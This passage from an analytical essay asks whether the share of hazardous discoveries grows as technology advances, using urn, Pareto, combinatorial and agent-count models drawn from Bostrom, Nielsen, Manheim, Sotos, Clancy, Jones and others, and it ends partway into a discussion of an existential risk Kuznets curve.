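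Nobody knows which tail describes real inventions, and people may disagree as much because of their training as because of the evidence. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, says that in his opinion people will one day discover cheap and simple ways to cause a catastrophe. He suspects that many economists are less worried because they have less sense than physicists and chemists of how much undiscovered potential the physical world holds. He adds that physicists often have poor intuitions about scarcity.

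The history of weapons doesn't prove that the share of discoveries that are dangerous has risen. Nielsen compares 1900, when the great powers could cause enormous destruction but not human extinction, with 1960, when they could plausibly threaten humanity's existence by using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. The comparison covers only the worst technology at each date, which tends to be more harmful when there are more innovations. In the Pareto model with a = 1.5, ten times as many innovations make the largest potential harm about 4.6 times as large, even if c never changes. Much more research could therefore have produced the hydrogen bomb without any rise in the hazardous share.

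The model also assumes that c multiplies the potential harm of every innovation, but a new board game is probably no more dangerous than one from 1900. If innovations like this make up a growing part of the total, the dangerous share rises more slowly. If the proportion of innovations that draw on the growing power fell by half, the dangerous share in the example above would rise 5.6-fold instead of elevenfold. It would fall if that proportion dropped below about an eleventh of its old level.

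### What raises the danger threshold

Richer societies put a larger share of their resources into safety. Clancy cites evidence that health has taken up a growing share of both research spending and total spending, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental regulations has risen steeply since 1970. But T depends on what this effort achieves, which these figures don't measure. For example, a hospital system can become much better at treating cancer without keeping more spare beds for a pandemic.

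Fire is a better example of a threshold that people have raised. According to Nielsen, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014, including on materials, building codes and detection. A dropped match is now less likely to burn down a neighbourhood, even though matches are as easy to light as ever. He mentions securing buildings against airborne pathogens as a similar idea for disease. Laboratory space at the second-highest level of biological containment costs very roughly $1,000 a square foot, within a small multiple of the price of property in San Francisco. So a rich society could afford a good deal of protection if it were frightened enough.

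Medicine can eliminate a specific danger. Nielsen points out that whether a pathogen can start a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems already recognize it, so the same organism may be catastrophic in one population and harmless in another. Detection and treatment, by contrast, help only if they work faster than the harm spreads. Sotos (2017) writes in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* that after an attack with a new pathogen, people would have to notice it, identify the agent, develop and test a remedy, manufacture perhaps billions of doses and administer them, all before the disease took hold.

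Protection on this scale usually needs the cooperation of a whole society, so Nielsen argues that it improves as fast as institutions do, while threats appear as fast as technology advances. A modest difference between these rates has a large effect over time. If c doubles every ten years and T every twenty, the Pareto share with a = 1.5 rises about 180-fold in a century, for example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 55.

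Society may be able to absorb more harm than people fear. Von Neumann was impressed by how well industrial life recovered after the Second World War, even in the worst-hit areas. But much of the world had escaped the fighting and could supply the damaged areas. If the whole Earth were harmed at once, there would be no undamaged region to help.

### What may lower it

Technology can also make society easier to break. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, starts from how systems come to depend on one another.

 

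Manheim compares a traditional family farm with a modern one. The traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals. If an animal died, the farmer could borrow another from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialized computer chips and remote servers, and a failure in any of these can disrupt thousands of farms on the same day.

If a system needs all of its N components, and component i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the chance that the system fails is

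1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × … × (1 − F_N)

A system with 100 components, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, has a 63 per cent chance of failing that year. If every component has an independent backup, the chance drops to about 1 per cent. If each backup comes from the same factory as the original and fails for the same reason, the chance returns to 63 per cent.

Shared suppliers are common and hard to see. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which the disaster had shut down. Manheim also cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, which found that 12 to 13 per cent of their direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further up the chain. Firms have too little reason to fix this, because a company can lose no more than its own existence and so ignores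 much of the damage its failure would do to others. Moderate spending on safety can even make matters worse, because failures become rarer and people have time to build more complicated systems before the next one.

Manheim derives a hypothesis from this to set beside Bostrom's. Under this hypothesis, if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. An accumulation of white and grey balls would be enough, without any black ones.

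Manheim discusses some of the objections. Computer networks, for example, have grown enormously without becoming fragile. He replies that engineers designed the networks to withstand the faults they expected, which does not protect against unexpected ones. Ecosystems are complex and resilient too, but they contain many species with overlapping roles, whereas engineers tend to remove duplication to save money. Competition between firms might provide similar variety, but Manheim thinks global markets are becoming more concentrated.

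Manheim's evidence for shared dependence is stronger than his evidence for collapse. A shortage of metallic paint is far less serious than the collapse of civilization, and the figure of 12 to 13 per cent describes one point in time, so it doesn't show whether dependence is increasing. Trade also protects people, because a region whose harvest fails can buy food from elsewhere. Manheim thinks the risk is probably not yet critical. He accepts that the hypothesis would fail if new technologies favoured robustness in every critical sector, if resources became so abundant that spare capacity was easy to provide, or if failures became easy to foresee.

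The threshold T has therefore probably moved in different directions for different harms. Wealth and trade have made a local crop failure easier to survive, while a fault in widely used software may do more damage than it could have when fewer people relied on it. Manheim's argument also implies that the hazardous share can understate the danger. If a thousand innovations each make society slightly more fragile but none exceeds the threshold alone, the share stays at zero even though the danger has grown.

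### More people with the same power

A technology can become more dangerous because more people can use it, even if each use does no more harm than before. Conversely, Bostrom notes that when a single incident would be more destructive, civilization can be vulnerable even if causing one is harder.

Sotos models access with two numbers. E is the number of people, groups or states able to end civilization, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident. If they act independently, the chance that civilization survives y years is

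(1 − P)^(E × y)

The median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years, where E is the number of people with the means of destruction and P is each person's chance of using it in a given year. Sotos puts E at about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. If a million people had the means and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of using it in a year, the median would be about 700 years.

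To see how large E could become, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for work on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more publications. These people might be able to exploit some future technique, but they could not yet end civilization, and Sotos says that far fewer were engineering organisms. The results depend just as much on P, for which he has no comparable data. With 180,000 capable people, the median is about 39 years if P is 1 in 10 million and about 3,900 years if it is 1 in a billion.

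Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe in the World with Exponentially Growing Technologies*, object that E would not stay constant in a technological civilization, because more people can buy equipment as it gets cheaper. Using the distribution of wealth in the United States, they estimate that halving a price roughly triples the number of people who can afford the product, though buyers also need the skill to use it. Sotos did consider growth in E, and found that an increase of 1 per cent a year cuts a median survival time of 600 years to about 190. He left growth out of his main model because exponential growth becomes absurd over very long periods.

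Shovelain and Turchin's example starts with one capable agent and gives each agent a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The accumulated probability of catastrophe rises from 1.4 per cent after ten years to 98.7 per cent after twenty, a period they call a "dangerous decade". They say the number of agents doubles every two years, but in the formula they plot it doubles every 1.4 years. The formula also multiplies the current number of agents by all the time that has passed, as if there had been that many from the beginning. If the number doubles every two years and each year's risk is based on the number of agents at the time, the rise from 1.4 to 98.7 per cent takes between 16 and 17 years.

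The pattern still holds after the correction. Because the number of agents grows so quickly, a tenfold error in the risk per agent moves the date of catastrophe by less than seven years. The date depends much more on whether growth continues. The corrected example ends with about 150,000 agents. If their number instead levelled off at 1,000, the combined risk would settle at 1 per cent a year, and the median wait for a catastrophe from then on would be 69 years.

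Shovelain and Turchin add a version in which the technology also becomes more dangerous, so both E and P grow. The probability then rises from negligible to nearly certain in under three years. However, they chose the growth rates for illustration, and the formula eventually gives each agent a probability above 1, as they acknowledge in their draft.

Both models treat the agents as independent, but real agents influence one another. Successful attackers attract imitators, which makes further attacks more likely. A small attack could also frighten governments into controls that make a large one less likely. Shovelain and Turchin similarly suggest, though not in their equations, that a smaller catastrophe might halt technological growth before a larger one became possible.

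Sotos's formula uses P, the chance per year that a person with the means to end civilisation does so. He argues that variation in P makes his survival times a best case, since a few unusually dangerous people matter more than many harmless ones. This is true when P differs between individuals, but uncertainty about a P that everyone shares makes survival more likely than the formula implies. Suppose that a million people have the means, and that P is equally likely to be zero for all of them or 2 in a billion for all of them. The average is 1 in a billion, for which the formula gives a 50 per cent chance of surviving 700 years and a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving 7,000. The true chances in this example are about 62 per cent and 50 per cent.

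Defence enters Sotos's model only through E, which counts people who could succeed despite existing protection. He doubts that defence could keep E at zero for long. If there were a million possible attacks and each took a year to counter, people could remain exposed for a million years. But defenders can sometimes work on several attacks at once, and clean air or protective equipment works against many pathogens. Shovelain and Turchin's equations leave out defence. If protection halved the risk per agent every two years, it would exactly offset a doubling in the number of agents over the same period, and the yearly risk would never rise. If it halved the risk every four years, the dangerous period would last about 33 years instead of 16 or 17.

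### How an old discovery becomes hazardous

A discovery can become dangerous long after it is made, as more people become able to use it. Suppose a technique counts as hazardous once there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody will end civilization with it within ten years, and each capable person has a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so each year. With 100 capable people, the chance over a decade is 0.01 per cent. With 10,000, it is 1 per cent. If the number of capable people starts at 100 and doubles every two years, the technique becomes hazardous in about 13 years.

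The danger from nuclear weapons knowledge can depend heavily on one remaining barrier, government control of fissile material. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, said that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. Nielsen reports that Taylor's published comments prompted at least two people to develop plausible designs of their own. If governments lost control of fissile material, decades-old knowledge would become far more dangerous without anyone learning anything new.

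When older innovations become hazardous, the dangerous share can appear to change even if new discoveries are as hazardous as before. Suppose two decades each produce a million innovations, 20 of them hazardous from the start. During the second decade, 30 innovations from the first also become hazardous because more people can use them. If we count each innovation when it becomes hazardous, the total rises from 20 in the first decade to 50 in the second, so the share appears to grow to two and a half times its earlier level. Counting by date of discovery instead gives 50 for the first decade and 20 for the second, so the share appears to fall. That fall may be temporary, since discoveries from the second decade have had less time to spread.

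## How the order and combination of discoveries affect the share

When balls are drawn blindly from a fixed urn, the expected share of dark balls, the hazardous discoveries, stays constant because a dark ball is equally likely to come up at any point. If an urn holds ten balls and two are dark, the chance that the first ball drawn is dark is 1/5. If it is dark, one of the remaining nine is dark; otherwise, two are. The chance that the second ball is dark is therefore 1/5 × 1/9 + 4/5 × 2/9 = 1/5, and the chance is the same for every later ball. Having more people draw empties the urn faster but doesn't change the expected share.

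The hazardous share of discoveries changes over time if danger correlates with depth in the urn and people draw from the top down. Suppose 100,000 possible innovations lie near the mouth of the urn, 1 in 1,000 of them hazardous, and another 100,000 lie deeper, 1 in 100 of them hazardous. Drawing at random from the whole urn would give an expected share of 0.55 per cent throughout, while drawing from the top would give 0.1 per cent for the first 100,000 and 1 per cent for the rest. Both orders yield 1,100 hazardous innovations once everything has been drawn.

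### Whether dangerous discoveries come early or late

The most destructive technologies seem to need long chains of earlier discoveries. As Bostrom recounts, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk in 1933, but making a bomb still took a vast government project. People have had much longer to try simple combinations of old materials. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) model technology as people combining and modifying the goods they already have, a process they think has been the same for at least 200,000 years. If fire, stone, plants and metal could together destroy a civilization, somebody would probably have found out. Any undiscovered technology that could do so is more likely to depend on many earlier discoveries.

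Lesser harms may follow the opposite pattern. Lead and asbestos need little processing, and people used both long before they had the toxicology to recognize their dangers. Chemists today can screen a new paint for toxicity before anyone sells it. Poisoning or burning something also generally takes fewer steps than building it, so crude ways of doing harm should appear early.

Whether the dangerous share rises or falls as capabilities grow may therefore depend on the threshold for calling a discovery dangerous. If the threshold is low enough to include toxic paint, the share could fall as fewer simple hazards remain to be discovered and people learn to spot new ones. At a threshold of a billion deaths, the share was presumably zero for most of history, so it could only rise.

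### Textures, strings and a narrow urn

Bostrom suggests making the urn more realistic in several ways, such as giving the balls textures that correlate with their colours, so that people get clues before they draw. These clues affect the share of dangerous discoveries only if people act on them, for example by avoiding balls that feel dangerous or by seeking them out for weapons.

He also imagines strings or elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags others along. Strings can create a trend even when nobody can see any colours. Suppose each pick also brings out every ball tied directly to it, and people have made enough random picks that one ball in ten would be out if there were no strings. A ball with no strings has a 10 per cent chance of being out, while a ball tied to four others has a 41 per cent chance, because picking any of the five brings it out. So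 well-connected discoveries tend to arrive early. If hazardous discoveries have more connections than harmless ones, their share starts high and falls as the less connected balls come out, and if they have fewer, it rises. Strings between hazardous balls would also make them arrive in clusters, which are easy to mistake for a trend.

Bostrom also describes his urn of inventions as "highly tubular", because some technologies have to come before others. He doesn't expect a society to use both jet planes and flint axes, for example. If the order is tightly constrained, the hazardous share of discoveries at any time depends on which technologies are within reach, and these may be quite unlike later ones. The discoveries made so far are then a sample of only the earlier technologies in the urn.

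### New ideas from old ones

In the tube, earlier discoveries make later ones reachable. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) bases a theory of economic growth on this idea. In the theory, researchers produce new ideas by combining old ones, much as an agricultural station cross-pollinates existing plants to get better varieties. Successful combinations can then be used in further combinations, as when the light bulb made desk lamps and headlights possible.

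The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of components. With n components there are n × (n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 components give 4,950 pairs and 1,000 give 499,500. If every pair counts as an innovation and a fixed 1 in 10,000 is hazardous, the expected number of hazardous pairs rises from about 0.5 to about 50. The hazardous share of pairs stays the same, but the number of hazardous pairs per component rises about tenfold, so someone who counted components as the innovations would see a rising share.

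Clancy's essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* models ideas combining in pairs over several rounds, starting with 100 ideas and assuming that 1 per cent of pairs are viable. The first round adds only 49 ideas and the second 61, but there are 1.6 million untested pairs by round five and 153 million by round six. If 1 in 10,000 of these pairs were hazardous, round six would contain about 15,300 hazardous pairs, compared with 160 in round five. People living through the early rounds could easily conclude that hazardous inventions are very rare.

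But nobody could afford to test all 153 million pairs. At $1 million per test, the entire US GDP of 2020 would pay for only 21 million. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn many possible ideas into usable ones. Under this limit, the yearly number of hazardous inventions grows with research budgets rather than with the number of possible combinations, which grows much faster.

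The limit also means that the share depends on which combinations people try. Clancy points out that 266 ideas have about as many possible combinations, of all sizes, as there are atoms in the observable universe. Inventors will examine only a tiny fraction of these, and they don't choose it at random. If the promising combinations are more dangerous than the rest, dangerous inventions will make up a larger share of actual inventions than of possible ones, and that share can change whenever inventors change how they search.

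### How hazards carry over to combinations

A constant share of hazardous pairs is an assumption. Suppose instead that each component has a probability q of being hazardous, independently of the others, and that an invention combines m of them. If one hazardous component is enough to make the whole invention hazardous, the share is

1 − (1 − q)^m

which rises with m. If every component has to be hazardous, the share is q^m, which falls very quickly. The table uses q = 1 per cent and adds a case in which an invention needs at least two hazardous components.

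| Components (m) | One is enough | Two are needed | All are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 1 in 10²⁰ |

The share of dangerous inventions falls only when the number of hazardous components needed to make an invention dangerous grows with the invention's size. If that number is fixed, a larger invention is more likely to contain enough of them. A falling share is probably rare, because it is hard to think of a real technology that is dangerous only if every part of it is.

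Rising complexity can still make inventions safer if some components are protective, like a fuse or a safety valve. Suppose each component has a 1 per cent chance of being hazardous and a 5 per cent chance of being protective, and one protective component neutralizes all the hazardous ones. The share of inventions that are hazardous then rises from 1 per cent for those with a single component to nearly 7 per cent at around 18 components, before falling to 0.4 per cent at 100.

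These formulas also leave out hazards that arise only when components are combined. In Bostrom's imaginary easy bomb, the glass, the metal and the battery are all harmless until someone puts them together. If each pair of components has a 1 in 1,000 chance of interacting dangerously, an invention with five components has ten pairs and a 1 per cent chance of being hazardous. An invention with ten components has 45 pairs and a 4.4 per cent chance.

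Some evidence suggests that m has grown. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, studied US patents from 1790 to 2010. The US Patent Office gives each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make it new, and it reclassifies older patents when it creates a code. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had a single code. By the end of the period only about 12 per cent did, and the average number of codes had slowly risen. If all the other patents had exactly two codes, the fall in single-code patents alone would raise the share with a hazardous component by about a quarter when q is small. The real increase in m may be larger or smaller than the codes suggest, because they cover only what is new about an invention, not everything in it.

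The value of q matters just as much. The number of codes grew about as fast as the number of patents until around 1870, when the creation of new codes slowed sharply. Since then inventors have mostly recombined existing components, and about 60 per cent of patents have introduced a new combination. Youn and colleagues also found that inventors use a few codes very heavily and many hardly at all, so q can change even if no one discovers a new hazardous component. If 1 per cent of components are hazardous but inventors choose each of those ten times as often as each of the others, hazardous components make up about 9 per cent of those used.

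Before 1930, about half of the patents with several technology codes combined different broad classes of technology. That share rose to about 70 per cent in the decades after the Second World War, but began falling around 1970 and is back to about half. If dangerous surprises come mainly from joining distant fields, which is plausible but unproven, a smaller proportion of combinations now carries that risk than in the post-war decades.

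### Inventions that change the danger of others

One discovery can also change how dangerous others are. Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of Bostrom, uses the term "antidotes" for inventions that make other inventions safer. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could each make an engineered virus less of a threat. Antidotes can also be institutional designs or ways of organizing people, since Bostrom counts these as technologies.

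If the urn also contains antidotes, the hazardous share of draws falls over time even when people draw at random. Suppose each potentially hazardous ball has one antidote in the urn and is hazardous only if people draw it before the antidote. Once people have drawn a fraction f of all the balls, the antidote is already out with probability f. The proportion of potentially hazardous balls that are still hazardous when drawn is therefore 1 − f, or (1 − f)³ if each has three independent antidotes, any one of which is enough.

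Other inventions make the remaining discoveries more dangerous. Bostrom advises thinking twice before speeding up DNA synthesis machines, because they would directly help people make dangerous organisms. If discoveries are hazardous only once some enabling invention exists, the proportion that are hazardous is f, the fraction of inventions already made. If each also has an antidote, the proportion is f × (1 − f).

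| Fraction of the urn drawn | One antidote | Three antidotes | An enabler, no antidote | An enabler and an antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 90% | 9% |

In the last column the share rises until people have drawn half the urn and then falls, so its direction depends on how far along humanity is. If people have drawn only 1 per cent of possible inventions, antidotes have barely begun to lower the share, and enablers will cause most of the change over the next few per cent.

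The order in which black balls and their antidotes are drawn matters, as well as the number of each. Tabarrok argues that there are almost certainly enough antidotes, assuming that at most about 1 in 500 million balls is black. That may be right, but a black ball and its single antidote are equally likely to be drawn first. If ten black balls have one antidote each, and drawing any of these balls unprotected is immediately fatal, the chance of drawing all ten antidotes in time is 1 in 1,024. With three antidotes per ball, the chance of drawing at least one for every ball in time is still only 5.6 per cent.

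Tabarrok proposes drawing more balls at a time, because a black ball that arrives together with its antidote does no harm. In the model, this helps only slightly. With 1,000 balls in the urn, drawing ten at a time lowers the chance that a given black ball comes out before its antidote from 50 per cent to about 49.5 per cent, and drawing 100 at a time lowers it to 45 per cent. The model also ignores the time it takes to make and distribute an antidote.

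Assuming that discoveries come in random order may also be too optimistic. Researchers usually need to know a pathogen before they can design a vaccine against it, so the antidote tends to come after the danger. General protection, such as clean air in buildings, can be developed without knowing the pathogen. Bostrom also allows that some dangers, possibly including nuclear weapons, may have no antidote.

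One invention can reduce some dangers and increase others. Tabarrok's example is research on cheaper vaccine manufacturing, which might also make pathogens easier to produce. Climate control would be dangerous in itself but could limit the damage from a supervolcano or a nuclear winter. Counting such inventions as only protective or only enabling would miss part of their effect on the share of dangerous discoveries.

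### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

As people use up the easy ideas, the remaining ones may take more work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort has risen substantially in a range of industries while research productivity has fallen sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the economy, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, according to The Register's article on an earlier version of the paper (*Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas*, 2017).

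The hazardous share stays level if harmful and harmless ideas become harder to find at the same rate, but rises if only the harmless ones do. Suppose 1 in 100 combinations works and 1 in 10,000 both works and is hazardous, so that 1 per cent of innovations are hazardous. If the proportion that works falls to 1 in 200 while hazardous ones remain as common as before, the share doubles to 2 per cent. The research of Bloom and colleagues can't establish which is happening, because it tracks things people want more of, such as chip density, crop yields and better medicine, and doesn't measure the effort needed to find a new poison.

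One reason to expect beneficial and harmful ideas to differ is that a beneficial idea usually has to improve on what people already have, while a harmful one doesn't. Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* models ideas as combinations of varying productivity. In Clancy's illustration of the model, productivity follows a normal distribution centred on zero. When the best existing technology has a productivity of 0, half of new combinations are improvements. The proportion falls to about one in six when the best existing productivity is 1, and to less than one in 3 million when it is 5.

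Suppose, though Jones doesn't assume this, that 1 combination in 10 million is hazardous at every stage, and that people count a combination as an innovation if it is either an improvement or hazardous. The hazardous share of innovations then starts at about 1 in 5 million and rises to about a quarter by the time productivity reaches 5. These numbers are extreme, but a hazardous discovery can matter even if it doesn't improve on earlier ones. People have no use for a worse light bulb, but a second-best way to make a pathogen can still kill people, especially if it avoids the controls on the best one.

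The same reasoning could apply to dangerous discoveries, since weapons also compete with one another. A new poison adds little danger if anyone who wanted one could already get something deadlier, so it may not deserve to count as a separate hazard. Defenders also remove attackers' easy options, for example by fixing software flaws, so harmful ideas can run out or become obsolete, as other ideas do.

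Clancy (2018), in *Inventing by combining pre-existing technologies*, modelled how discovery both uses up ideas and replenishes them. Inventors exhaust the best combinations, but they also learn which components work together, which makes new combinations feasible. More than 80 years of US patents fitted this pattern. The effect on the hazardous share depends on which fields the learning happens in. For example, a laboratory that learns to combine two viruses safely also learns something about combining more dangerous ones.

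Some economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. An essay published by the OECD gives the example of US corn yields, which rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre per year between 1980 and 2008 with roughly constant research. Annual growth slowed from 1.5 to 1 per cent, which Bloom and colleagues would count as falling research productivity, but productivity didn't fall if it is defined by absolute gains. Absolute gains determine when a hazard crosses a fixed danger threshold. A weapon whose potential death toll grows by the same number every decade will eventually cross the threshold, even if its percentage growth slows.

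Other critics have new data. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched US patents to records of all private-sector employers. Patents per research dollar fell among publicly listed companies but rose between 1977 and 2017 among firms as a whole. A firm that spent 1 per cent more on research tended to get 0.26 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and 0.48 per cent more by the 2010s. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that returns to research in US manufacturing rose sharply from 1976 to 2018, though new ideas also became obsolete faster. They accept that narrow fields do run out of ideas, as chip design has where it has reached physical limits.

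Patents are only a subset of ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and a dangerous finding in a scientific paper may never appear in one. Neither study separates harmful ideas from harmless ones. If the critics are right, we have less reason to think that a shortage of good ideas is pushing the hazardous share up. Hazardous innovations per research dollar would also be rising, unless their share of all innovations has fallen enough to compensate.

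The overall share of discoveries that are dangerous can also change when research moves between fields, even if the share within each field stays constant. Fort and colleagues found that manufacturing firms' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 per cent in the 1970s to 12 per cent in the 2010s, while the share from firms in information and professional services grew. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 manufacturing breakthroughs is hazardous, compared with 1 in 10,000 breakthroughs elsewhere. The shift would then cut the hazardous share of all breakthroughs by almost three quarters. If the two rates were swapped, the shift would make that share 2.6 times as large.

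## What steers research towards or away from harm

People steer research by choosing what to fund and what to work on, and their choices can change the hazardous share of innovations even if the pool of possible inventions stays the same. If 1 in 1,000 possible projects is hazardous, but researchers pursue hazardous projects only a tenth as often as harmless ones, about 1 in 10,000 innovations will be hazardous. If they start pursuing them half as often as harmless ones, the share rises to about 1 in 2,000.

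### Why invention has leaned towards benefit

In New Things Under the Sun, Clancy gives three reasons why technology has so far done more good than harm. The first is that invention takes work, and people usually do it because they want to use the result or sell it. Few customers will pay for something that hurts them.

The need for customers protects buyers better than it protects anyone else. Governments willingly buy new bombs, and the people they mean to bomb have no say in the sale. Drivers get the full benefit of the petrol they burn, while the carbon dioxide warms everyone's climate. Buyers also can't refuse a harm that nobody has noticed, which is how asbestos and lead paint reached the market. So the need for customers mostly weeds out inventions that are obviously bad for their users, and few of those would have threatened civilization anyway. It doesn't do even that reliably, since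 people willingly buy harmful drugs. Sandberg notes that criminals have kept inventing new drugs and new ways to make them through decades of enforcement.

Clancy's second reason is that frontier research needs many collaborators. Teams of specialists have been getting larger. People with a beneficial project can recruit openly, while people who want to hurt others have to recruit in secret. If each member of a secret project has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, a team of two stays hidden 90 per cent of the time, a team of 20 only 36 per cent of the time, and a team of 100 less than 1 per cent of the time.

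Needing a large team is much less of a barrier to states than to criminals and small groups. A government can pay good salaries, punish leaks and persuade scientists that the work is patriotic, and exposing a project doesn't necessarily stop it. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and built the atomic bomb. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan and Apollo projects probably each brought their technology forward by a decade or more.

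Secrecy slows military research. Since 1952 the US government has had formal power to order that patents be kept secret if they could harm national security. Sandberg cites research finding that these orders kept inventions out of the public domain and reduced follow-on invention, even after the government lifted them. This supports Clancy's argument, though secrecy also keeps outsiders from studying a danger and preparing for it.

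The third reason is that people who try to stop harmful technology also get better tools, such as wiretaps, satellites and wastewater monitoring. Clancy expects open, beneficial research to advance faster than clandestine work. In a democracy, the authorities that represent the common interest should then have the better tools.

How much the tools help depends on what the authorities are looking for. Wiretaps won't reveal a side effect that nobody suspects, but better scientific instruments may. No higher authority polices states' weapons research, and authoritarian governments can use the same surveillance to oppress people, as Clancy acknowledges. Sandberg concludes from a long list of past bans that control works best when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. It tends to fail when people can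 develop the technology cheaply in small places.

A pressure can lower the hazardous share over time only if it strengthens as capabilities grow. Buyers' self-interest probably works much as it did a century ago. Research teams have grown and surveillance has increased, which should have made malicious private invention rarer relative to other invention. Neither change has restrained military research much, whose contribution to the hazardous share depends mainly on how much governments want new weapons.

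### Research as people grow richer

How much danger people will accept also depends on how rich they already are. New Things Under the Sun describes an example by Jones in which AI raises income growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. If doubling income always adds the same amount to wellbeing, people would choose to run the AI for 40 years, which would raise their incomes more than fiftyfold but carry a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If wellbeing has a ceiling, they would stop after four or five years, with incomes up by about half and a 4 per cent chance that everyone had died.

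Stopping is a blunt remedy, so Jones (2016) also models a society that can move its scientists between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. Two numbers determine how the scientists are divided. The first, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The second, which we can call h, is the percentage by which the death rate falls when health spending rises by 1 per cent.

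Suppose consumption and health spending both grow by 1 per cent. Once people are rich, the value of a life rises about γ − 1 per cent faster than consumption. But the death rate falls by h per cent, which leaves fewer deaths to prevent. If γ − 1 is greater than h, life-saving research becomes steadily more attractive and draws scientists away from other work. If it is smaller, research shifts towards raising consumption.

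US death rates, adjusted for age, fell by 1.2 per cent a year between 1960 and 2007, while real health spending rose by 4.1 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an h of about 0.29. That is probably too high, because it treats the whole decline as a result of health spending, and more careful estimates range from 0.10 to 0.25. Research should therefore shift towards saving lives if γ is above about 1.3. Many estimates of γ are higher than that, but a few are below 1. Studies of how the value people place on their own lives changes with income also disagree. Some find that it rises more slowly than income, and others that it rises about twice as fast.

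With plausible values for these numbers, Jones finds that consumption should eventually grow at 33 to 79 per cent of the rate it could reach, because so many scientists work on survival instead.

The composition of research has moved in the predicted direction. Describing this work in NBER's *Research Summary* (2013), Jones adds that the share of national income spent on health has risen in every OECD country with data.

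| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health as a share of US research spending | 7% (1960) | 25% (2007) | Jones |
| Health as a share of OECD research spending | 9% (1991) | 16% (2006) | Jones |
| Health spending as a share of US GDP | 5% (1960) | Over 17% (about 2013) | NBER |
| Drugs and medical devices as a share of US patents | 4% (1963) | Over 13% (1999) | Jones |
| The same share, in Clancy's longer series | About 2% (long-run level) | Over 10% | New Things Under the Sun |

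Other factors could have caused much of this. Jones accepts that health spending may have risen for separate reasons and drawn research towards health. Older populations also need more medicine. Clancy adds that rich governments have tended to devote more of their non-defence research to health and the environment, but a figure that excludes defence can't show whether research as a whole has moved away from weapons.

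Health research is also a poor proxy for protection against catastrophe. Most of it addresses illnesses that people expect to get, such as cancer and heart disease, so they have good reason to pay for it. Preventing a global disaster benefits everyone, including people who pay nothing. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. By Nielsen's figure, the United States alone spent 3,000 times as much on fire safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think Ord's number probably greatly understates the relevant effort, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and many projects with several aims.

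Even taken at face value, the patent trend would change the hazardous share only a little. If drugs and devices were never hazardous and the hazard rate in other fields stayed the same, a rise in medical patents from 2 to 10 per cent of the total would cut the hazardous share by only 8 per cent. But some medical research, especially work on viruses, creates hazards. If medical patents were three times as likely as others to be hazardous, the same rise would increase the share by 15 per cent.

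Research on alternative energy may be a better sign of a change in priorities, because it addresses a danger that everyone shares. Clancy suggests in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) that the sharp growth of this research can be read as a shift to safety. He says elsewhere, though, that evidence about climate change was mounting at the same time, so wealth can't explain all of the growth.

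### The existential risk Kuznets curve

A society can put more effort into safety every year and still become less safe if the dangers grow faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that, under good policy, existential risk could rise and then fall with development. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed it for income inequality.

They begin with pure state risk, which removes the speed term from the earlier formula and leaves a hazard rate of δ̄ × A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology. A hypothetical planner for the whole world chooses x, the fraction of possible consumption that society enjoys. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot and the future that a catastrophe would destroy is worth relatively little, so the planner leaves x at 1 and the hazard rate grows at α times the growth rate of technology. Later, when extra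 consumption is worth much less and the future is worth more, the planner starts to sacrifice consumption and the hazard rate falls.

The curve and the chance of permanent survival depend on these conditions:

- **α is above zero.** New technology always makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same, so any fall in risk has to come from policy.
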